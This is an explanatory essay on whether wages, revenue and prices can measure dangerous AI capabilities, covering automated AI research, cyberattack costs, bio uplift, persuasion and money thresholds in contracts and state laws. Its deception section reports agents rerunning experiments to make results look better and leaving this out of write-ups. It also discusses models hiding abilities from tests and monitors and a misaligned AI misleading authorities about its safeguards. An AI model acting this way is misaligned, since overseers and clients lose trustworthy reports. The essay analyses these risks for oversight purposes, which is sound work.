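Neither a rising nor a falling wage is a reliable sign of what AI can do. Pay in a single occupation might rise as AI becomes able to do the simple tasks and fall once it can do the expert ones, so a weak system and a strong one could leave the wage at the same level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that such opposing effects may be canceling out in the ADP data, though employers may also just be slow to change salaries.

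Wage statistics remain ambiguous even if AI transforms the whole economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. If the two groups were equally large and would otherwise have earned the same, average pay would be about 11% higher than without AI.

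### Could the danger come before the growth?

GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, avoids the problem of wages moving both ways, and some forecasters have used it to define how fast AI is taking off. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that it would be a poor warning. What matters for safety, on this view, is the "point of no return," when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both be *effects* of AI's abilities, and each would follow the relevant ability after some delay. Growth gives a warning only if

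ability(growth) + delay(growth) < ability(danger) + delay(danger),

where "ability" is the date when AI becomes capable enough to cause the effect. If AI became capable of both in the same month, but firms needed five years to raise growth and a catastrophe needed one, the warning would come four years late.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect AI to have major effects before economic statistics show them. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than people in many jobs, and companies have to build factories and displace established competitors. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run would hardly affect GDP, but it might be enough to guide a political faction. A misaligned AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities that its safeguards worked and that the critics were paranoid. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off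 the market.

In a historical parallel, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. In a forum discussion of the essay, a critic argued that things were already speeding up by 1700, and Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP.

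The argument shows that growth and danger are only loosely connected, not that danger will come first. Kokotajlo accepts that growth might speed up years before AI becomes dangerous. One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth might speed up only after AI had automated, say, 30% of human tasks, and that it is at least plausible that AI could by then also do one of the dangerous things.

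That seems right about GDP, but the objection still works for narrower economic indicators. Kokotajlo concedes that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure. Later events fit this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion in 2026, while total factor productivity showed no break from its recent trend.

### The case for a gradual path

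Those who expect the economy to change before AI can do all of people's work argue that an AI able to do a fifth of it should come first, and that companies have every reason to use it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects such a "slow takeoff," which he defines roughly as world output doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) models takeoff as starting when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Getting from 20% to all tasks would then take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

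But "could readily do" describes ability, much as wage value does, and GDP responds only once firms use the AI. On the gradual path, regulators would therefore see a timely warning in the national accounts only if adoption keeps up with ability.

The national accounts can't yet show which path the economy is on. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, AI raises US GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%, but almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The muted effects so far fit the mildest scenario and the early part of the most extreme one equally well. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether dangerous abilities would arrive before the growth.

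Christiano's definition would set a very late threshold, because output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. In the extreme scenario, American growth reaches only 15% a year in 2030, when nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and labor's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%.

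## Which dangerous capabilities have a market price?

National accounts cover all the work an economy pays for, but a safety threshold concerns a few specific abilities. The price of a skill can help set that threshold only if people sell the skill, more dangerous levels of it cost more, and a regulator could learn the price before the developer releases the model or starts using it internally. Dangerous capabilities differ a lot in which of these conditions they meet.

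### Research jobs as thresholds

AI research seems best suited to a wage-based threshold, because developers have defined this danger in terms of jobs. Anthropic's older threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes it possible to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep up that pace for several months.

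Most people can understand a threshold based on a junior researcher's job more easily than a score of 161 on the Epoch index, but the job changes over time. A junior researcher who now hands most of the coding to an AI system gets more done than one who had to write it all in 2023, so the job has become harder for an AI system to match. OpenAI's framework deals with this by comparing AI systems with what its researchers could do in 2024, much as a wage-value index uses prices from a base year.

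A threshold based on a job's salary would be less stable than one based on the job itself. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was trying to catch up and few people had the experience it wanted, but research hadn't become harder. An index that used researchers' current pay would have scored AI higher for the same work.

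The job wording also doesn't specify how to tell whether a model can do the job. Anthropic's tests had largely stopped being useful by February 2026, when it reported on the risks from Claude Opus 4.6. In one test described by SmarterX, the model had to make low-level code run faster. It reached a 427-fold speedup, well past the 300-fold mark that represented 40 hours of human work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but they said it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%.

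METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's most important criticism applies to any threshold defined as the ability to take over a job. AI could speed up research a great deal before it can replace a single researcher. If staff really were getting two and a half times as much done, the threshold might still go unmet for a long time while progress accelerated.

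### From jobs to the pace of progress

Anthropic's current policy replaces the job-based threshold with a doubling in the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 also requires that the speedup plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

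In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a figure for how much of the company's research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the calculation. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task, one step below full autonomy, when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises.

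By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% and did none fully autonomously. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges that other labs don't measure this in the same way and that a Claude grader may share the errors of the Claude it is grading.

The share of research that AI leads is hard to convert into a speed. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another. The research would take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. But AI takes time on the tasks it leads and speeds up many others, so the true speedup could be lower or higher.

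Anthropic's estimate of the speedup came very close to its threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company put the speedup at less than twofold, but had become less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR saw a private version of the company's report and, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calculated from it that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

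METR then made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures:

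| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause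 and that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can't settle this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a Georgetown University research center, finds that the public learns about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

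Revenue would not have filled the gap. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by two thirds in the third quarter of 2026, while METR's staff were finding that progress had roughly doubled.

### What would the extra research cost to buy?

In principle, an evaluator could put a wage value on AI's contribution by asking how many researchers Anthropic would have had to hire instead. Cotra works out how much extra labor a doubling requires. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Let *c* be the share of past progress that came from more computing power. If total progress doubles and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

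(2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

This is 2.5 if *c* is one third and 3 if it is one half, which matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3. Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times the labor. Because the size of the speedup is uncertain, Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, which takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to around 10 times.

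Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends on the assumption about experiments. If computing power matters more than labor, the same doubling requires a much larger boost to labor.

Cotra compares the effect to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, however many. Hiring ten people doesn't make one person's thinking ten times faster. If no group of people could finish the work in the time available, it may have no wage value.

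Single research projects are easier to compare. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose agents that had never seen the paper, cut them off from the internet and gave each one 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

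| Agent | Share of the human method's gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None |

Sol's figure was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from earlier work that the model had already learned. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still couldn't match the original result, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea once you have it.

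These results are consistent with METR's. An assistant that sets up experiments in an afternoon can make a research team much faster even if it can't run a project alone. A threshold worded as a job would miss this speedup, since none of these agents could replace the paper's researchers. A wage total that counted only finished projects would miss it too. The human method also had no price, because its inventors published it for anyone to use.

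### Cyberattack

People sell hacking skills in several ways. Companies employ testers to break into their networks, software makers pay bounties to those who report flaws, and brokers buy secret flaws to resell, mostly to governments. Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, and the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way to break into an iPhone. Another broker, Zerodium, offered $1 million in 2015.

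The rise in price mostly reflects better defenses. As iPhones get harder to break into, fewer people can do it and buyers have to pay more. So for one well-protected product, the price is a fair guide to the skill required, and a model that could reliably find security flaws in it would be very good at hacking.

A flaw's price is a much worse guide to the harm it can do, because price depends on who wants the flaw and what they can afford. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free program for software logging, exposed a vast number of servers around the world. Volunteers maintained the program, and the foundation that publishes it paid no bounties at the time. Equipment in hospitals and waterworks often attracts few bounty hunters, and breaking into it may take less skill than breaking into a phone.

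The price of a secret software flaw also depends on the flaw staying secret. If many copies of a model can find the same flaw, a broker has no reason to pay millions for it, and the software's maker will probably fix it soon. Prices could therefore fall just as the ability to attack spreads.

Some tests score models in dollars. *BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 25 real software systems with 40 flaws, for which people had received bounties of $10 to $30,485. The best agent at finding flaws succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, worth $3,720, and the best at repairing them succeeded on 90%, worth $14,422. Another agent exploited 67.5% of the flaws after being given a description of them. Exploiting flaws is the closest of the three tasks to an attack, but the results include no dollar total for it.

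Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) measures capability by the money AI agents can steal. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so a thief who finds a flaw in one can take what it holds. In a simulation, AI agents took $4.6 million from contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The dollar figure measures the damage directly, which is rare among these dangers. But it also depends on how much money each contract holds, so the same flaw could be worth $1,000 or $10 million.

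The same study shows why the cost of an attack matters as much as the proceeds. Agents searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694. For one of the agents, the search cost $3,476, so it was barely profitable. Cheaper computing would make the search more profitable, even with the same model.

Larger attacks have become cheap too. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real attack would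 probably cost more. Still, the institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyberattack.

To see what a low cost changes, suppose an attacker expects to gain *g* from a successful attack, each attempt costs *k*, and a share *q* of attempts succeed. An attack pays if

*q* × *g* > *k*.

If a successful attack brings in $20,000 and a skilled team charges $10,000 per attempt (both figures are invented), attacks are profitable only if more than half succeed. At $168 per attempt, they are profitable if more than one in 119 succeeds. Many small firms that were never worth a skilled attacker's time would become worth attacking.

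Income from security work could fall as AI gets better at it. Suppose companies buy 1,000 network tests a year at $10,000 each, spending $10 million in total. If AI brings the price down to $500 and companies buy five times as many, the total falls to $2.5 million. Under a threshold based on that income, the capability would appear to have shrunk by three quarters, even though far more people could afford it. Wages for human testers might also fall, or they might rise if companies hired more testers to deal with new attacks.

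An agent could pass the break-even test for its own earnings just by becoming cheaper to run, which was a weakness of that test. For cyberattacks, however, cheaper computing does add to the danger. An evaluator would need to keep the target network fixed and report the average cost per success, *k*/*q*, which includes the cost of failed attempts. This should be based on the cost of computing rather than the developer's list price, because a criminal with a stolen or open-weight model doesn't pay the developer.

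Cost has two drawbacks as a warning. First, evaluators can't calculate it until a model succeeds at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never took over this network, so the cost per success went straight from undefined to a few hundred dollars or less. For an earlier warning, evaluators would have to watch how far failed attempts get, or use a range of easier networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's smaller and weakly defended network. Second, cost matters less for governments, which can easily spend millions on an attack. For them, it matters more whether a model makes possible something that their own hackers can't do.

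### Biological and chemical weapons

Lawful research in biology and chemistry has a price, but that price is unrelated to how much harm the knowledge could do. For example, the US National Institutes of Health sets the pay scale for the postdoctoral researchers it funds by years of experience, so the scale is the same for someone who studies a dangerous virus as for someone who studies fruit fly genetics.

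Even within one laboratory, the most dangerous skills may not be the best paid. Scientists who plan experiments earn more than the technicians who carry them out. But Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives hands-on laboratory skill as an example of what experts may consider the main obstacle for a novice. If they are right, the most worrying skill belongs to some of the laboratory's lower-paid staff.

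A pharmaceutical company pays a biologist for what one more expert adds to its work. The danger from a model depends on how many people without that expertise it enables to do something they couldn't do before, and no employer pays for that. A model that added nothing to an expert's work would have no value to the company, but it could still be very dangerous when used by a novice.

Uplift studies directly measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a model, and both groups attempt the same harmless tasks, chosen to require the same skills as steps in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of a single suspected obstacle from simulations of a longer sequence of steps. The simulations take more work, but they don't depend on experts guessing the right obstacle in advance.

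The measured benefit of AI can depend heavily on whether people write a plan or do the work. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants drafted plans. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with the model averaged 63%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 who had AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

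The laboratory result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but not very precise. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the risk. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, it would have needed about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as it had. The models were also old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, so developers use quicker tests to decide which models need an uplift study.

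A model may also score low because it refuses to help, and someone might later get around that refusal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for refusals and for models that underperform on purpose. Wage and revenue figures would not reveal either problem.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has many market prices because canvassers, salespeople, advertisers and lobbyists all sell it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

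Wage value can't reflect that threefold difference. If an AI does a job at least as well as a person, its work is valued at what the person is paid, with nothing extra for doing it better. If a canvasser earns $20 an hour, the AI's work is valued at $20 an hour whether it raises as much money as the canvasser or three times as much. The same limit applies to any skill in which AI overtakes people, but it matters most for persuasion, which is dangerous mainly when it works much better than people are used to.

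The donations reflect the difference, and an evaluator could run such a test before release. But a donation depends on the cause as well as the persuader. Someone who gives $5 to a children's charity after a short chat might never change their vote, and raising money for a charity isn't harmful. A canvasser's pay is no better as a sign of danger, since a harmless cause pays about the same as a campaign that spreads lies about an election.

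Scale adds to the problem, because a canvasser can talk to only a few people an hour, while a developer can run a model in a million conversations at once. The price per conversation would then be close to zero when the total influence was greatest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, so that framework has no persuasion threshold for a price to replace.

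### Deception and evading oversight

Wages provide no information about an AI's ability to hide its intentions from its developer's monitoring system, because no human occupation consists of doing this. Poker players, actors and undercover police officers are paid partly to deceive people, but their pay also covers many other skills, and none of them has to fool software that reads their reasoning. Fraudsters earn money by lying, but they don't report their income.

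Deception can inflate both wage value and an agent's earnings, because a client may accept bad work that the agent has made look good. A model that concealed its abilities during testing would lower its score, so the same dollar figure could come from an honest model of moderate ability or from a very capable one that was hiding its ability.

In the Epoch AI experiment, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They noticed it because they read the transcripts and checked each result. A client who saw only the finished report might well have paid for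 the work.

Some developers also test directly whether a model can deceive people or get around controls, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A model that is good at deception may recognize these tests and behave well. Measuring revenue or wages can't solve that problem, and a test that rewards profit may make it worse.

### The dangers side by side

| Danger | Do people sell the skill? | Does the price rise with the danger? | Could a regulator see the price before release? | More direct measure |
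|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes, in salaried jobs | Only loosely, because pay also follows competition for staff | Only with access to the company's records | Pace of AI progress and AI's part in it |
| Cyberattack | Yes, through jobs, bounties and brokers | With difficulty, but not reliably with harm | Yes, if testers price the results themselves | Cost per successful attack on a fixed network |
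| Biological and chemical weapons | Only the legal research | No | No | Uplift studies with novices |
| Persuasion | Yes, in canvassing, sales and advertising | No | Only in a trial such as one with real donations | Comparison with professional persuaders |
| Deception and evading oversight | Not as an occupation | There is no price | No | Direct tests and reading of transcripts |

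## What happens when a contract, law or safety policy relies on a money figure?

Microsoft and OpenAI signed the only known contract that tied advanced AI to a sum of money, and they have since removed that link. California and New York also use a money figure in their AI safety laws, but to decide which companies must follow the rules rather than which models are dangerous.

### The $100 billion definition

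When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it gained commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would end once OpenAI built AGI, so the contract had to define AGI. The definition became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes it as a highly autonomous system "that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* explains that this is hard to apply because the economic value of many jobs is unclear, and it may be impossible to judge a system's performance until firms deploy it.

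A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to their AGI clause. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could earn the full profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The news site The Information revealed these terms in December 2024, and Willison (2026) quotes its report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

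That figure came from the investors' terms, not from any measurement of AI. Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and it had invested about $13 billion by then. The number makes sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would keep its access until the technology was good enough to repay it in full. But if the investors had negotiated twice the profit, a system would have had to be able to earn twice as much to count as AGI.

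Profit is also a worse measure of ability than revenue, because it depends on what a company spends. In late 2024, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes. It was still losing billions in the third quarter of 2026, although its models had improved greatly. The contract avoided part of this problem by using what the systems *could* earn. But accounts don't show that figure, so the two companies would have had to agree on an estimate.

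OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite financial interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Reuters reports that these payments would essentially stop at AGI. At 20%, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would be $2 billion.

OpenAI (2025) announced a partial solution in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts had to confirm it, so neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could settle the question alone. The decision also mattered less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first, though the revenue payments would still end once the panel confirmed AGI. The panel didn't make AGI easier to recognize, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no public definition, criteria or list of members. The companies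 chose a measurable limit where it had to work immediately. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models had to stay within set amounts of computing power.

In April 2026 the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI (2026) says the payments will continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The change removed the main source of future disputes, because accountants can check a date and a cap, but it also took AI's abilities out of the contract.

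Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after a disaster. Vague terms in these bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and many payouts now depend on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Neither side can change the wind speed, an advantage Reuters doesn't mention. A developer's profits are also easy to observe once earned, but the developer can change them by hiring more staff or cutting its prices.

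### Revenue in AI safety laws

The laws combine a money figure with an amount of training computation, and a company has to exceed both before the full duties apply.

| Rule | Training computation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | More than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one that qualifies | More than $100 million spent on computing to train such models |
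| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer above the computation figure to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework with their own capability thresholds, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law therefore uses revenue to determine which companies have to set capability thresholds, not as a capability threshold itself.

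California's lawmakers negotiated the $500 million figure. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare small startups. By September lawmakers had raised it to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025). In the law, they describe the companies they mean to regulate as "well-resourced" and acknowledge that smaller ones may pose a catastrophic risk in the future.

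A figure based on the previous calendar year can be badly out of date. If Anthropic's run rate grew steadily during 2024, its revenue that year was roughly $370 million. If the California law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the full duties until the end of December, when its run rate was $9 billion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model that had helped people draft much better plans in its biological weapons trial, in May 2025.

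The computation threshold can also leave out strong models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall below it, so California's law wouldn't treat them as frontier models, no matter how much Anthropic earns from them.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a threshold based on spending. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into…*, reported in December 2025 that the governor wanted to use California's revenue figure instead, which would leave out developers that had built powerful models but were not yet selling much. The change became law in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act no longer covers models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Lapowsky's sources said the original wording on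 distillation was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so neither state's law now stops a release because of what a model can do.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold based on users instead of revenue. The European Commission can put a model in the Act's stricter class even if training it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's reach is one of the criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A price cut can't lower that count, but it stays at zero until the developer releases the model.

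Revenue works much better for setting fines, because a fine has to be large enough for the company to care, and revenue is a reasonable guide to how large that is. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but about 0.0015% for one that earns $68 billion, as Anthropic did on an annualized basis in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic (2026) proposes penalties that grow with a company's global revenue in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

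### Revenue, computation or research spending

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the fullest case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and, according to Lapowsky, helps fund a political group that attacked the RAISE Act's sponsor. They want rules to spare small companies that can't afford large legal teams. A company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors, and it knows its revenue, whereas a model's cost can be very hard to determine.

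Their example is a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's freely available Llama on the output of one of DeepSeek's own models. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost closer to $1 billion. A law with a $100 million cost threshold would have to specify which figure counts. They also expect any threshold set at a fixed amount of computation to become outdated as computers get faster.

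This is a good argument about paperwork but a weaker one about danger, because a model that costs under $1,000 to finish can be dangerous before anyone has paid to use it. A company with low revenue may also have billions from investors. The effect of a threshold also depends heavily on where it is set. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion and a Colorado proposal with one of $5 million. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI would both fall below the Texas threshold.

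Supporters of compute thresholds put more weight on timing. A developer knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts, but can count users or measure a model's impact only after release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above a certain amount of computation, and restrict a model only if the tests find such capabilities. The threshold would also spare startups, because few can afford a training run of that size.

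Transformer's argument assumes that the most capable models use the most computation in training. This was fair when GPT-4 was a leading model, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models now makes it doubtful. Transformer foresaw part of the problem and suggested also counting the computation used for reinforcement learning, as California and New York now do. Anthropic proposes a figure one-tenth of theirs and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

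A third possibility is to regulate companies by how much they spend on research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay on regulating AI companies as a whole instead of model by model. Anthropic's proposal includes research spending as an alternative to revenue, so a laboratory that spent $1 billion a year on research without selling anything would still be covered if it trained a large enough model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies that would currently qualify.

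Research spending is recorded before a model's release and includes work on models the developer never sells. But it rises when companies compete for staff with huge bonuses, and it falls when someone finds a cheaper way to train models. A company that distills a rival's model may spend very little on its own research.

### How to stay below $500 million

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a law applies to developers once their annual revenue reaches $500 million, and one developer's customers pay $550 million a year for its models. The developer has several ways to report $490 million instead.

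| What the developer does | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Cuts prices by 11% and sells no more than before | Measuring the amount of use as well as revenue |
| Delivers $60 million of work in January instead of December | Averaging revenue over a longer period |
| Sells the model as part of an office package and credits $60 million of the price to the other software | Counting all revenue, as California does |
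| Moves $60 million of sales to a subsidiary | Counting affiliates, as California does |
| Sells $300 million through a cloud company that keeps 20%, and counts only its own share | Saying in the law that the full customer price counts |
| Keeps its strongest model for internal use and gives up $60 million in sales | Testing internal models whatever the company earns |

California's law already prevents two of these. But it defines affiliates by control, so a developer could license its model to an independent company that makes most of the sales. The law also refers to "gross revenues" without specifying how to treat sales through a cloud partner, which Anthropic and OpenAI have accounted for differently.

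Cutting prices alone would not reliably lower a developer's revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that customers use more when prices drop, so revenue would hardly fall unless the developer also limited how much it sold. A developer short of computing power might have to limit sales anyway.

The developer's incentive depends on what happens at the threshold. If it keeps a share *m* of each extra dollar of sales as profit, and complying with the law costs *C*, it gains by giving up sales of *D* to stay below the line whenever

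*m* × *D* < *C*.

With a profit margin *m* of 50% and compliance costs of $5 million, a company would give up at most $10 million in sales to stay below a $500 million threshold, so only companies with revenue between $500 million and $510 million have a reason to shrink. Present laws create roughly this situation, since they mostly require documents. If crossing the threshold meant holding back a new model at a cost of $1 billion, the same company would give up as much as $2 billion in sales to avoid it. Firms do respond to such thresholds. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms have just under 50 employees, the number at which extra labor rules begin.

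Some of these responses could increase the danger. A developer can avoid earning revenue from a model by publishing it for anyone to download, but it then can't monitor users or withdraw the model. If two companies build equally capable models, and one sells access to customers it has checked while the other gives its model away, a revenue trigger would require stronger safeguards only from the first. A developer can also avoid revenue by using a model only internally, where it may still speed up the company's AI research.

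All this is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Anthropic's revenue has closely followed its models' scores on the Epoch index, but over that period the company had an incentive to sell as much as it could. If a law demanded expensive safeguards at $100 billion, Anthropic would have a reason to stay at $99 billion, and the pattern would probably fail at the threshold, where the regulator needed it.

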